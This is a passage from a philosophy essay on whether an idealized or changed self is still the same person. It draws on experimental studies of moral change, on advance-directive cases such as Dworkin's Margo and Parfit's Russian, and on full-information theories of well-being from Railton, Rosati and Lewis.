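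Participants rated how much the patient still seemed like the same person underneath, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The averages were 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. The three diseases interfered with daily life to about the same degree, so severity does not explain the differences in ratings.

Strohminger and Nichols then used a statistical model to separate the effects of different symptoms. Moral change was by far the best predictor of whether the patient seemed to be someone else. Other symptoms being equal, an increase of one standard deviation in moral change went with an increase of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity change. The corresponding figure for language problems was 0.15, and memory loss had no measurable effect. Even among the Alzheimer's patients, moral change was the only reliable predictor.

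These answers come from people with much more at stake than online volunteers, but the same relative described both the patient's moral traits and the patient's identity. A wife who already felt that she was living with a stranger might therefore have remembered her husband as more honest and generous than he had been, a problem that the imagined cases avoid. The study also couldn't show what families would say about a relative who became kinder, because these diseases mostly make people worse.

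### The same change in opposite directions

In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, a railroad worker. He survived, but became so much harsher that friends said he was "no longer Gage". Philosophers often cite him to show that a large enough change of character seems to end one person and begin another. In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) noticed that Gage also changed for the worse, and separated the size of the change from its direction.

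Tobia gave 140 people one of two stories about a man named Phineas. In one, he is extremely kind before an accident and extremely cruel after it. In the other, he is extremely cruel before and extremely kind after. Participants then read about two characters who disagree about him. Art thinks Phineas is the same person, though changed, while Bart thinks Phineas no longer exists and the man after the accident is someone else. On a scale from 1 (strongly agree with Art) to 7 (strongly agree with Bart), the average was 2.61 when Phineas improved and 3.26 when he got worse. The amount of change was the same in both stories, so its direction must have caused the difference in ratings.

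A second experiment, also with 140 people, used Parfit's young Russian who fears losing his ideals. In Parfit's version, he means to give his land to the peasants and later wants to keep it. In Tobia's reversed version, he means to keep the land and later wants to give it away. The averages were 3.63 for the original and 2.85 for the reversed story. All four averages from the two experiments are below 4, so participants usually sided with Art that the man was the same person, though they were less confident of this when he got worse.

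People judge themselves similarly. The other groups in Molouki and Bartels's first study imagined that their characteristics would improve or worsen. The average disruption was 27 for improvement, 50 for worsening, and 44 when the question did not specify a direction.

One explanation is that people believe everyone has a "true self" deep down, and that this self is good. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that observers are more likely to see a person's true self in behaviour they consider morally good than in behaviour they consider bad. On this view, a cruel man who becomes kind has revealed his true self, while a kind man who becomes cruel has lost touch with his. Lee and Feldman (2025) replicated two of the three studies, and their replication has been accepted by PCI RR, a service that reviews study plans before researchers collect data. According to their reply to the reviewers,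 participants gave good changes an average true-self rating of 68.4, against 54.9 for bad ones. Neutral changes scored lower than either, so people still see some connection between bad changes and the true self.

### An argument for the idealized self

These results suggest a reply to the different-person objection. An idealized self is by definition an improved self. If people regard an improved person as the same person and a corrupted one as someone else, then ordinary thinking about identity counts against premise 1, that the idealized self is not you. On this reply, the fully informed Agnes would be Agnes at her best, and Agnes would become a different person only if she became cruel or deluded.

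The evidence for this is weaker than it appears, because improvement still makes someone seem like a different person, though less so than getting worse does. Some of the highest scores in the pill study were for losing bad traits. Curing someone of psychopathy scored 74, more than taking away their empathy, and curing someone of being a jerk scored 64. The old friend who had become forgiving, honest or generous scored between 61 and 62, while every change in memory scored 49 or lower. *Investigating the Moral Self*, a summary of later work on the effect, also reports that positive and negative moral changes both disrupt identity more than memory loss does. If Agnes became patient and impartial, she might therefore seem more changed than if she had amnesia, though less changed than if she became cruel.

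How disruptive a change seems also depends on whether people expect it. In a second study, Molouki and Bartels asked 299 people to choose characteristics that they expected to improve, stay the same or worsen, and then to imagine each outcome. Improvement had a disruption score of only 19 for a characteristic that people expected to improve, but 43 for one that they expected to worsen, about the same as the 39 for the decline they expected. Agnes may expect to become a little wiser with age, but she does not expect a thousand years of reflection. The low scores for improvement come mostly from changes that people could imagine as part of an ordinary life, and an extreme idealization goes far beyond those.

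The experiments also describe changes within a single life, so they fit the branching reading, in which Agnes starts learning tomorrow. In the other-life reading, the idealized Agnes grew up differently and was never the devout baker. She did not improve from an earlier self, so it is unclear whether people would judge her as they judged the kinder Phineas.

### Whose idea of improvement

Participants also decide for themselves what counts as an improvement. Newman and colleagues found that observers' own moral values affect what they see as another person's true self. In one such experiment, liberals and conservatives read the same description of a man who believed that homosexuality was wrong but wanted to sleep with other men. Liberals were more likely to say that the desire belonged to his true self, while conservatives were more likely to say that the belief did.

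Tobia's first experiment avoids disagreement over what counts as an improvement, because nearly everyone agrees that a man who enjoys harming people would be better if he enjoyed helping them. His second does not avoid it entirely, since giving the land to the peasants is an improvement only to those who approve of it. The last version of Agnes is more controversial still. A neighbour who thinks that religion has held Agnes back will probably see her loss of faith as growth and say that she has become herself. Her priest will see it as a decline and may say that he no longer knows her. The asymmetry predicts both reactions, so we cannot use it to decide which of them is right.

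The studies of people's own futures have the same limitation. Molouki and Bartels's forty characteristics included "religious or spiritual faith." A believer who imagines that her faith will *improve* presumably imagines it growing deeper or steadier, not disappearing. We would learn nothing from her answer about how she would regard a wiser self who had stopped believing. People found unspecified changes nearly as disruptive as changes for the worse, and Agnes might react similarly if a theorist told her that she would change without calling the change an improvement.

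In a third study, with 310 people, Molouki and Bartels found that desires also matter. When people wanted a characteristic to improve, the average score was 33 if they imagined it staying the same and 15 if they imagined it improving. Staying the same can therefore make people feel less like themselves if they had hoped to improve. This fits More's claim that people have less reason to mind losing connectedness when a change brings them closer to their ideal self. It also supports idealizing Agnes as patient, since she wants to be patient. But participants wanted to keep 79 percent of the moral characteristics they chose as they were, so the traits that matter most to identity are also the ones people least want a theorist to alter.

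These findings may not apply outside the societies that produced them, since nearly all the participants in the main studies were American or spoke English as their first language. Cognition and Culture's *Is there really no such thing as the true self?*, a commentary on a review by Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, accepts that people in different cultures share the idea of a good true self. *Truth and consequences*, another commentary in the same series, argues instead that an independent, authentic self is a peculiar convention of a wealthy minority, and that most people understand themselves through their roles and relationships. It also objects that the review hardly defines morality, so much of what the review counts as moral may be local social norms. If so, even a result found in every country could hide disagreement between countries about which changes are improvements.

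### Similarity or identity

Someone who says that Jim is "not the same person" may mean that he no longer exists, or only that he is very unlike his old self. In *Nothing Personal* (2018), Starmans and Bloom argue that many of these experiments fail to distinguish the two meanings, and so cannot support conclusions about how people think of identity. Schwenkler and colleagues, in *One—But Not the Same*, raise the same doubt about Tobia's work and the 2014 study by Strohminger and Nichols. The doubt applies especially to the questions put to patients' families. A woman can say that her husband seems like a stranger and still sign his hospital forms as his wife. When experimenters use simple objects to explain the two meanings and then ask which one applies to a changed person, the answers fit similarity better than identity.

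Tobia tried to prevent the confusion by having Bart say that one person had died and a different one now existed. With this plain wording, most participants leaned toward Art. Some of those who leaned toward Bart may still have been exaggerating, as people do when they say "I'm not myself today", and Tobia allows for this. He argues that if the direction of a change has nothing to do with identity, we have reason, given his results, to distrust the intuitions that philosophers have drawn from Gage and the Russian. If direction is part of identity, then a theory of identity has to include judgments of value. Anyone who takes the second view and says that the cruel Phineas is literally someone else has to explain why he still seems to be his mother's son and to owe his old taxes.

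De Freitas and colleagues (2018) reply to Starmans and Bloom that the simplest explanation of the findings is that people think moral goodness defines a person, so someone who loses it is gone. This explains the asymmetry between the two stories, which similarity alone does not. The kind Phineas and the cruel Phineas are equally dissimilar whichever comes first, so participants judging only similarity should have given both stories the same score. But Starmans and Bloom could answer that people give some differences more weight when they judge similarity, including a turn to cruelty. The asymmetry shows that participants were not just counting shared features, but it does not show that they had numerical identity in mind.

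Urminsky and Bartels give a more modest reply in *Identity, Personal Continuity, and Psychological Connectedness across Time and over Transformation*. They point out that someone whose grandmother has dementia may say both that they lost her long ago and that they visited her today, without feeling inconsistent. Urminsky and Bartels think such remarks concern *personal continuity*, meaning how much of what defines a person persists. Personal continuity differs from numerical identity because it comes in degrees, and from similarity because it can survive large changes if they are part of how someone expects to develop. This seems to be the best account of most of the data. It also means that the data are about the loose sense of "the same person", and in that sense the weak part of the different-person objection is premise 2, about special standing.

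Experiments on pain show that people also have another way of thinking about survival. In *Does cognitive psychology imply pluralism about the self?*, Register describes a study by Nichols and Bruno in which 72 percent of participants said that a man would feel pain after a procedure that wiped his mind. Yet when asked directly, more than 80 percent rejected the claim that a future person could be you without having any of your memories. Tierney and colleagues found a similar split. People thought they deserved less punishment for past cheating if they were less connected to the self who had cheated, but a weaker connection to their future self did not reduce their dread of a root canal. Their dread resembles Weber's reaction to Amnesiac and does not depend on whether the later self is better or worse.

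Most philosophers would say that these findings don't settle who is who, since people can be mistaken about identity. Register, however, defends a view on which a later individual is you only if people regard that individual as you, so what a person is depends partly on how people think. This view would be hard to apply to Agnes. If her own attitudes count, the faithless woman may not be her, and if her community's attitudes count, the answer may depend on whether she lives among believers.

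### Sameness and deference

None of these experimenters asked separately whether a person should do what a changed self wants. Tobia's second experiment comes closest, because it concerns whether the older Russian can release his wife from her promise. But Art holds both that he is the same man and that he can release her, while Bart denies both. A participant who thought that he was the same man but still had no right to undo the promise had no answer that fit. An experimenter would have to ask about identity and authority separately to learn whether people connect them.

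There is better evidence that people care more about a later self when they feel continuous with it. Urminsky and Bartels describe a study in which graduating college students read either that graduation would change who they were or that their identity would stay fixed. The students then chose between a gift certificate worth $120 in a week and others worth up to $240 in a year. Those who had read about change were more likely to take the earlier one. They were less willing to wait for the benefit of a later self who seemed less like them, which is how Parfit thought a person might reasonably behave. But the study measured concern for a later self who was going to exist and spend the money, and didn't test whether people would defer to that self.

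The asymmetry gives people less reason to defer to their idealized selves than it seems to. People call a changed person the same partly because they already think the change was good. Suppose Agnes's neighbour argues that she should listen to the Agnes who has lost her faith, because that woman is the true Agnes. If he calls her the true Agnes only because he thinks losing her faith was an improvement, he has given Agnes no new reason to agree with him about faith.

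These intuitions still help predict whose advice Agnes would accept as her own. She would probably recognize herself in a more patient woman who still loved her brother and went to church, and might listen to that woman's advice about the girl at the counter. She would be much less likely to recognize herself in the woman who wants the bakery sold.

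## Real cases in which one self decides for a changed self

Doctors have to decide whether one self's wishes should govern a later self who wants something else, a question the experiments left out. An advance directive is a document in which a competent person states which treatments they would accept or refuse if they became unable to decide. By the time doctors consult it, the patient may have forgotten signing it and may no longer care about the things that led them to sign.

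The best-known example combines a real patient with an imagined directive. As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. *Advance Directives* (Carter, 2022) retells his account, in which Margo painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no apparent order, and was one of the happiest people Firlik had ever known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin then asked readers to imagine that Margo, while healthy, had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. *The Impact of Personal Identity on Advance Directives* (Gligorov and Vitrano, 2011) discusses a version in which she has pneumonia that antibiotics would easily cure, and she asks for the antibiotics.

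Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, whom Gligorov and Vitrano quote, say that a directive has moral authority only if the person who signed it is the person who will receive or go without the treatment, but that the illnesses that bring directives into force often destroy the psychological continuity that may be necessary for being the same person. Gligorov and Vitrano compare signing a directive to making a promise, which can bind only the person who makes it. If the woman with dementia is not the same person as the healthy Margo, then Margo has refused antibiotics for someone else.

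### Dworkin and the earlier self

Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, thinks we should respect even a person's bad decisions because autonomy protects the ability to shape a whole life by one's own values. Someone with severe dementia has lost that ability, but Margo used it while she was healthy to decide how her life should end. Dworkin rejects the view that we should respect decisions because people usually know their own interests best, since we also let people smoke when they agree that smoking is bad for them. That view would also give little support to directives, because the signer has never experienced the condition they are deciding about.

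Dworkin argues that a person's decision stands until they change their mind while still in charge of their life, a principle he calls *precedent autonomy*. His example is a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If he begs while in his right mind, doctors should give him the blood. But if an accident has deranged him, and he will be appalled when he recovers and learns of the transfusion, Dworkin thinks that giving him the blood would violate his autonomy despite his pleas. His future regret can't be the whole explanation, because doctors should honour a sane man's plea even if they know he will regret it tomorrow.

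The deranged Witness will recover, however, and have to live with having received the blood, while Margo will never recover to learn that she took antibiotics. Dworkin's comparison shows that regret alone does not decide the matter, but it doesn't show that the Witness's earlier decision should still be followed if he were never going to recover. Some psychiatric patients sign "Ulysses contracts", in which they instruct doctors to treat them even if they later refuse. Gligorov and Vitrano would enforce these contracts because the patients will probably regain their old values once treatment works. They would not enforce Margo's directive, because she will not regain hers.

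Dworkin also argues that the directive is good for Margo. As Carter explains, he separates experiential interests, which are in activities we enjoy, from critical interests, which are in what makes a life better as a whole. Margo enjoys painting, but she can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so Dworkin relies on the last view she had. His reasoning assumes that Margo is the same person before and after dementia. Dworkin believes that identity survives even the most serious dementia, and he admits that many of his conclusions depend on this.

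### Dresser and the present patient

Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, sides with the woman who wants the antibiotics. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. In an earlier article, quoted in Franklin-Hall's *Remaining True to Ourselves* (2024), she holds that a patient's interests depend on their present physical and mental capacities. She calls it "nonsense" to claim that dignity or privacy affects the well-being of many patients whose mental abilities are severely damaged.

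Dresser's position is easiest to accept if the healthy Margo refused treatment because she expected dementia to be miserable. In that case she was wrong, and her mistake is no reason to let a contented woman die. But Margo had been fiercely independent, and she might have foreseen that she would be happy with dementia and still not have wanted her life to end that way. Her contentment alone does not justify overriding that wish, so Dresser needs the stronger claim that the wish stopped mattering to Margo's good when Margo could no longer understand it.

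### How much continuity a directive needs

Buchanan and Brock think that someone needs very little psychological continuity to remain the same person. If the law required a lot, dementia would often count as destroying the person who signed an advance directive and leaving a new person whom the directive cannot bind. If it requires only a little, an injury severe enough to end the signer will almost always leave no person at all, and the directive can then operate like a will. They choose the low threshold because contracts, marriages, property and criminal liability all depend on treating people as the same over time. They would give directives nearly the force of a competent patient's present decision, with some exceptions, such as when better treatments have appeared or the signer's choice was rash.

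Avoiding the cost of reissuing marriage certificates is a sensible reason for a court to treat Margo as the woman who signed. It is much weaker evidence that she is that woman, because the cost doesn't affect what dementia does to a mind.

Gligorov and Vitrano accept that Margo is the same person but deny that this settles what her doctor should do. They think the answer depends on how similar she is to her earlier self, and especially on whether she still holds the values behind the directive. She no longer cares about independence, so the directive lapses. They would give directives roughly the authority of a parent's decision for a child. A Jehovah's Witness, for example, may refuse a blood transfusion for himself but not for his daughter.

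Their test cancels Margo's directive about dementia because she no longer thinks as she did when she was healthy, but that is the situation she wrote it for. The test would still let her refuse treatment in advance for a permanent coma, when she would have no new wishes that conflict with the old ones, but many people who sign directives fear dementia more.

The philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil suggests instead that dementia breaks down the existing self rather than creating a new one. If that is right, the healthy Margo was not making decisions for a different person. But someone whose self is breaking down can still enjoy painting and ask for medicine, so the doctor must still decide whether to follow Margo's earlier wishes or her present ones.

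Persad (2019), in *Advance directives, personal identity, and the body*, defends advance directives even on the assumption that dementia produces a different individual. The defence appeals to rights over one's own body that continue after death, which would give the signer a claim that does not depend on being the patient. Such a claim is easy to accept for a corpse, but harder for a living patient, since on this assumption someone else now lives in the body.

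### Whether former values still count

Franklin-Hall prefers cases with lower stakes, because questions of life and death can make every disagreement look like a choice between two selves. Mr. Amato is content in his care home and walks around half-dressed, though he used to think privacy was essential to living with dignity. Ms. Bell delights in giving away heirlooms she once badly wanted to keep in the family. Their children have to decide whether those old values still bear on what is good for their parents.

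Dresser thinks a person's former values do not count. Dworkin and the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska think they do, but only once the person's present outlook has lost its authority. For Dworkin, that happens when the person can no longer think about their life as a whole, and in Jaworska's later work, only when they can no longer care about anything. Franklin-Hall objects that Jaworska's view has a strange consequence. If Ms. Bell stopped caring about the heirlooms at eighty-five and about everything else at eighty-eight, keeping them in the family would stop being good for her at eighty-five and become good for her again at eighty-eight.

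Franklin-Hall proposes to consider each value separately. A former value no longer counts if the person has revised it, and she has revised it only if she is *answerable* for the change, meaning that she can still understand what she used to value and why. Don once wanted to stay a bachelor all his life and is now happily married with a child. He finds his old outlook alien but can see what was attractive about it, so he has revised it. Mr. O'Connor, Jaworska's example, was a devout man whose religious beliefs faded as Alzheimer's disease destroyed his capacity for complex reasoning. He never gave them up himself, so he can't explain the change. As Dennis McKerlie says of such patients, "the disease changed her mind." Franklin-Hall would therefore still give some weight to Mr. O'Connor's faith, along with whatever he cares about now.

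When old and new concerns conflict, Franklin-Hall constructs an adviser much like Railton's A+. He imagines the person as she was just before her illness, watching her present self and sympathizing with what that self now wants. He asks what she would choose if she knew she was about to take that self's place. This partly answers Shemmer's objection that full information does not guarantee goodwill, because the healthy Ms. Bell has a selfish reason to care whether the later Ms. Bell will be happy: she expects to become her.

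According to Franklin-Hall, Hawkins thinks something can benefit you directly only if you respond well to it at the time, or would if you knew about it. He disagrees, and gives the example of Jay, who longs for his daughter to forgive him. When she does, he hears her message but is so ill that it only annoys him, and he dies without recovering. Franklin-Hall thinks her forgiveness was still good for Jay, because his illness had kept him from being fully himself. This is persuasive for a few hours of illness, when Jay's love for his daughter is presumably intact, but less so for Mr. O'Connor, whose old convictions may be gone for good.

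### The Russian's promise

Parfit's young Russian is closer to idealization than Margo is in one respect, because his older self hasn't lost any abilities. In case he loses his ideals before he inherits his estates, the young man signs a document that will automatically give the land to the peasants unless his wife consents to revoke it. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her, "I regard my ideals as essential to me," and wants her to think of any man who has lost them as someone else. In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document.

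A person to whom we have made a promise can usually release us from it. One exception is when their judgment is impaired. For example, a smoker in the middle of a craving can't release a friend who has promised to withhold cigarettes. The older Russian's judgment is not impaired, so Parfit infers that his wife can consider herself still bound only if she thinks that, in some sense, he is not the man to whom she made the promise. In her view, that man has gone and can't release her, much as the dead can't release us from a promise to look after their children. Parfit says his theory of identity makes her attitude more plausible, but he does not claim that it follows from the theory.

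Dworkin and Franklin-Hall would probably both side with the older man, who changed his mind while in charge of his life and can understand what he gave up. The idea of separate selves undermined Margo's directive, but here it supports the earlier self. This is because the young Russian relies on a promise his wife made to him, while Margo tries to control what happens to the later woman. Yet the young Russian is also giving away an inheritance he has not received, and if the older man really were someone else, he would be giving away another man's estates.

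The wife may have changed too. Parfit thinks it is less obvious that people's promises can bind their own later selves. If she is as different from the young bride as her husband is from the young socialist, the reasoning that prevents him from releasing her from the promise may also mean that it never bound her.

### Choosing among a person's conflicting preferences

Economists face a version of this problem when people plan to save and then spend the money. Some describe such a person as a far-sighted planner and a short-sighted doer, and take the planner's side. Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, ask what justifies this. They picture a life as a sequence of a hundred selves. The first prefers A to B, and the last prefers B to A. One rule lets the present self decide, and another lets the first self decide for the rest. A third follows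 the majority, but the fifty-one selves who form it may be the short-sighted ones. A fourth counts only the fully rational self. Each rule looks arbitrary unless there is an independent reason to choose it.

They propose to work out what makes a person persist over time before looking for a rule. A rule based on preferences has an advantage over one based on social norms if psychological relations make someone the same person, and a disadvantage if social relations do. But after reviewing psychological, physical, narrative and sociological theories of persistence, they find that all have serious problems and that philosophers agree on none of them.

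Even an agreed theory of identity would leave most of the question open, just as identity could not settle which of two fully informed Agneses to follow when they gave opposite advice. Mitrouchev and Buonomo describe John, who wavers between an academic career and travelling the world, and they say they are not explaining which preference is better for him. Any theory that counts him as one person counts the scholar and the traveller equally as John.

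In *The Just Soul*, Sebo takes the opposite approach and assumes from the start that identity is not what matters in morality. He asks you to imagine that you are a poet who rises early and that your friend Doug is a punk musician who stays up all night. An evil scientist destroys both your bodies and builds a single new one, which has your mind by day and Doug's by night. You and Doug come to share memories, then most of your beliefs and desires, and finally a life story told as "I". Sebo says that at every stage it would be wrong to ruin Doug's nights to get your own way. By the end, you and Doug are like the day self and night self of an ordinary person who wants an early start in the morning but a drink in the evening. Sebo concludes that even these selves are separate units of moral concern and owe each other a fair compromise.

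The two selves can owe each other more than strangers do because they share so much, but they also gain rights to interfere with each other. If a fair compromise gives each of you four hours of sleep, you may, in an extreme case, put a sleeping pill in Doug's food. Most people will find it harder to accept that an ordinary person wrongs anyone by pouring tonight's beer down the drain. Sebo's argument also depends on conditions he takes from Rawls. The two selves must have different aims, share scarce resources, have roughly similar powers and be able to harm each other. Healthy Margo and Margo with dementia do not meet these conditions, because healthy Margo is far more capable and Margo with dementia cannot harm her.

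### Comparison with idealization

The table sets the two main cases beside the last version of Agnes, who wants the actual Agnes to want to sell the bakery.

| | Margo's directive | The Russian's promise | The idealized Agnes's wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable self | The one who decides | Neither | The one whose wish it is |
| Did that self make a real decision? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who lives with the result? | Margo with dementia | The older Russian | The actual Agnes |

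Dworkin's argument does not extend to idealized selves. Precedent autonomy protects a choice that the healthy Margo made, but the idealized Agnes has made no choice, and a theorist can only predict what she would choose. Dworkin's test for autonomy is whether someone has the general capacity to live by her own values. The actual Agnes has that capacity, and it makes no difference that someone else might have more of it, so on his principles her refusal to sell should stand. She could ask an AI to follow her idealized self, and that request would be a real decision like Margo's, but she could withdraw it the next day.

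Buchanan and Brock's low threshold doesn't help show that the idealized Agnes is the same person as the actual Agnes either. They adopted it to protect marriages and contracts, and the idealized Agnes has no marriage or contracts to protect because she never exists.

Dresser's concern for whoever has to live with a decision also applies to idealized selves, and more strongly than in Margo's case. When the healthy Margo signed, she at least expected to become the patient. The idealized Agnes does not expect to become the actual Agnes, which is why Railton and Franklin-Hall have to ask their advisers to imagine being in the actual person's place.

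Margo's case also shows that a more capable self can want a less capable self to die even though the less capable self is enjoying life. The healthy Margo could only guess what dementia would be like, so full information would correct some of her mistakes, but it might not remove her distaste. Gligorov and Vitrano suggest that Margo is happy partly because she can no longer compare her life with the one she had. An idealized self could compare Agnes's life with every life open to a far greater mind, and might look down on running a bakery as much as the healthy Margo looked down on painting the same picture every day.

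Franklin-Hall's idea of answerability may be the most useful for judging an idealization. A wiser self who has dropped a value has revised it only if she can still understand why it mattered, though we usually assume she dropped it because she recognized it as mistaken. If the idealized Agnes remembers what prayer gave her and can still feel its appeal, she is like Don, and Agnes has reason to ask why her idealized self stopped praying. If the improvements have left her unable to see what anyone finds in prayer, she is like Mr. O'Connor in that respect, however much cleverer she has become, and her lack of faith is no evidence that Agnes's faith is a mistake.

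## Whether an idealized self must be you for its wishes to count

If the last version of Agnes, who wants the bakery sold, is someone else, then according to premise 2 of the different-person objection, her wishes have no more claim on Agnes than any wise stranger's advice would.

That sounds right about an ordinary stranger but less clearly right about Agnes's idealized self, because a theorist can only describe that self by starting from Agnes, and much of what it wants may depend on what Agnes is like now.

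### Rosati and the chocolate-hater

Connie Rosati gives the best support for premise 2. She starts from internalism about a person's good, the requirement that your good must connect with what you care about. Shemmer explains how she applies this to full-information theories. If your good is what your fully informed self would want for you, then learning that this self wants something for you should have some pull on you, even if the thing itself still doesn't appeal to you. Rosati thinks it may have no pull, because becoming fully informed changes a person's capacities and personality, and the actual person may protest that the informed person is "not really her".

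Norlin (1995) illustrates the complaint with someone who hates chocolate. She need not order black bottom pie, a chocolate dessert, just because an imaginary self who is obsessed with chocolate wants her to.

The example works best against a theory that gives people their idealized selves' preferences. Railton asks instead what the idealized self would want to want in the actual person's position, and an idealized self who loves chocolate would presumably skip the pie if she imagined hating chocolate. The comparison is stronger when the idealized self can't set her new concerns aside. Norlin's blunt woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her idealized self has more empathy and will probably want her to be more tactful. That wish is better founded than a craving for pie, since the friends really are uncomfortable. But if the blunt woman doesn't mind hurting people, the fact that a kinder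 woman would mind may move her no more than the chocolate lover's enthusiasm moves the chocolate-hater.

Norlin treats whether real people would be this indifferent as an open empirical question. Railton expects they would not be. People usually wonder whether something they want is good for them because they suspect they know too little about it or about themselves. Learning that, with full information, they would still want their actual selves to want it should ease that worry, and learning the opposite should make it worse. Railton admits this effect may be merely psychological rather than required by reason. The effect is also likely to be weaker when the information comes with a new personality, because Agnes could then blame the change of mind on the personality.

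Rosati has a further reason to doubt that the idealized self can speak for anyone. One person can compare licorice and peach ice cream because eating one rather than the other does not change their tastes. But choosing whether to live attentively to other people's feelings or to ignore them also means choosing which sensibilities to develop, and normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain sort of person. According to Norlin, Rosati thinks an adviser who could appreciate both would be too much of a chameleon to have a personality that preferred one. Such an adviser would be nobody in particular, and so could hardly be Agnes. Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible.

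Don Loeb makes a related criticism. Noggle lists Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* with the work of Rosati, Sobel and others who ask how your well-being could *consist* in satisfying the desires of an almost godlike being. This criticism applies only if the idealized self's wishes are supposed to make things good for you. Wishes can guide someone without doing that, as a doctor's wishes can guide a patient.

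Rosati doesn't quite accept premise 2. Shemmer reports that Rosati does not require the idealized self to be the same person as the actual self in the ordinary sense. She thinks an informed self can have authority if it addresses the concerns that lead people to seek a better-informed standpoint, such as the fear of making a mistake. But she worries that becoming fully informed changes a personality so much that it might introduce repugnant traits. This worry is about the idealized self's character, and it would remain even if the idealized self were certainly Agnes, since someone can become cruel and still be the same person.

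Sarch (2010) rejects internalism, the requirement behind Rosati's argument. He examines five arguments she gives for it and concludes that none succeeds. If he is right, Agnes's indifference to her idealized self's wishes doesn't show that those wishes are irrelevant to her good. But full-information theorists can't easily welcome this conclusion. As Noggle points out, theories that link well-being to desire are attractive largely because they explain why a person's well-being matters to her.

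### Dispositions of the actual person

A defender of full-information theories can deny that these theories appeal to the wishes of anyone other than Agnes. Saying that a glass would break if you dropped it describes the glass as it is now, unbroken. In the same way, saying what Agnes would want if she knew more may describe the actual Agnes.

David Lewis proposes a theory of this kind in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989. He defines values as the things we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it, and conditions are ideal when we have full imaginative acquaintance with the thing, meaning that we vividly grasp what it would be like. Sobel explains that this matches what we ordinarily do when we are unsure whether something would be good for us. We try to imagine it more fully, and we trust our desires more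 as we succeed.

Lewis notes that his definition raises the question of who "we" are. Norlin shows why this matters through a comparison with colour. On a standard account, a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. Agnes can carry a dress to the window to see its colour properly, and the daylight improves the conditions without changing her eyes. If idealization is like daylight, her reaction is still her own, but if it is more like an eye transplant, we may learn only about the new eyes from the reaction.

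Many corrections supply missing facts without changing what a person fundamentally cares about. In an example from *On the limits of idealized values*, Alfred wants his puppy Doggo to be happy, unaware that Doggo is an unconscious robot. If he knew, he would stop caring about Doggo in this way. It is natural to treat this as a fact about Alfred now, because his concern for animals already depends on their ability to feel.

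Railton compares wanting something with finding sugar sweet. Sugar tastes sweet because of how the taster, the sugar and the surroundings are constituted, and he calls these facts the *reduction basis* of the sweetness. A person's good has a reduction basis too. Lonnie's includes the state of his body, the fluids available to him, his present tastes and his ability to acquire certain new ones. These facts make clear fluids good for him, and they also explain why Lonnie-Plus would want him to want them. Tad, another dehydrated traveller, happens to want clear fluids, drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. Railton's explanation is that Tad's wants fit his interests better.

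Railton adds a comparison with radioactive decay. An ideally informed person judges that a uranium sample has a one-in-five chance of decaying at a certain rate. The laws of physics and the state of the sample explain that judgment, but the judgment does not explain why the chance is one in five. It would be absurd to object that the person making the judgment is not the uranium. Railton also suggests that a general theory of how desires vary with beliefs might one day let philosophers stop mentioning the imaginary A+. Thornton, reviewing Railton's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, likewise emphasizes that claims about what A+ would want are made true by facts about the actual person, not by other possible worlds.

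If this is right, premise 2 is false. The idealized self's wishes have special standing even if it would not be you, because they express something about you, which a stranger's wishes ordinarily do not.

Noggle's reply to defenders of the ideal observer applies here too. A different description doesn't change whose desires the theorist is using. After a large idealization, they are still the desires of imaginary people very unlike you.

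A standard case from the philosophy of dispositions supports him. A sorcerer watches over a sturdy glass and would make it brittle the moment anyone dropped it. The glass would break if dropped, but it is not fragile now, because the fragility would come from the sorcerer. Similarly, Agnes might want to sell the bakery after a certain idealization even though nothing about her now inclines her to sell. The wish might come from the impartiality the theorist gave her. Railton could answer that she must already be the sort of person whom idealization would change in this way. But a strong enough treatment would change almost anyone, and Agnes may also be the sort of person who would sell the bakery if a cult recruited her.

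It is also hard to say which facts belong to the reduction basis without relying on the idealized self's character. Railton defines it as the facts about A and his circumstances that A+ would combine with general knowledge in deciding what to want in A's place. Any sensible adviser would consider Lonnie's dehydration and ignore the colour of his suitcase. But the two fully informed Agneses with different upbringings know everything about the actual Agnes and disagree about the bakery because they weigh the facts differently, so something besides facts about the actual Agnes explains that difference.

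Zhuang finds a similar problem with things that are good for their own sake. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because they restore his health, but music is supposed to be good for David in itself. Zhuang sees three ways to explain why idealized David would want the actual David to go to the festival, and argues that each fails:

- If nobody else can know what idealized David would want, David's good depends on an unexplained personal preference, and the theory may be circular.
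- If we infer it from what David already wants, his good depends on his present state of mind, which Zhuang thinks is incompatible with Railton's realism.
- If we infer it from the fact that he would love music once idealized, it is unclear why this gives the actual David any reason to go.

Railton has a good answer to the objection about David's present state of mind. He requires a person's good to be independent of what anyone *thinks* it is, and facts about David's desires can meet that requirement. The difficulty about idealized David's love of music is more serious. Railton could treat David's ability to enjoy music as a fact about him now, which is plausible if he would love it at his first concert, but much less plausible if he would love it only after ten years of training and a change of temperament. The appeal to dispositions therefore works when idealization lets a person respond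 to something new, but it weakens the more the idealization itself creates the response.

### Evidence about a person's good

Another reply gives up the claim that the idealized self's wishes make anything good and treats them only as evidence of what is good. Sobel distinguishes desires that *ground* a person's good, by making things good for her, from desires that merely *track* it. On this reply, the idealized Agnes's wishes only track what is good for Agnes.

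David Enoch, whose argument Sobel discusses, thinks idealization makes most sense on this reading. If you want to know the time, it is reasonable to charge your watch, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch made it three o'clock by showing three, charging it would not make it more accurate. Enoch argues that a theorist who corrects Agnes's desires before consulting them likewise seems to assume there is already a fact about her good that the corrected desires can reflect accurately.

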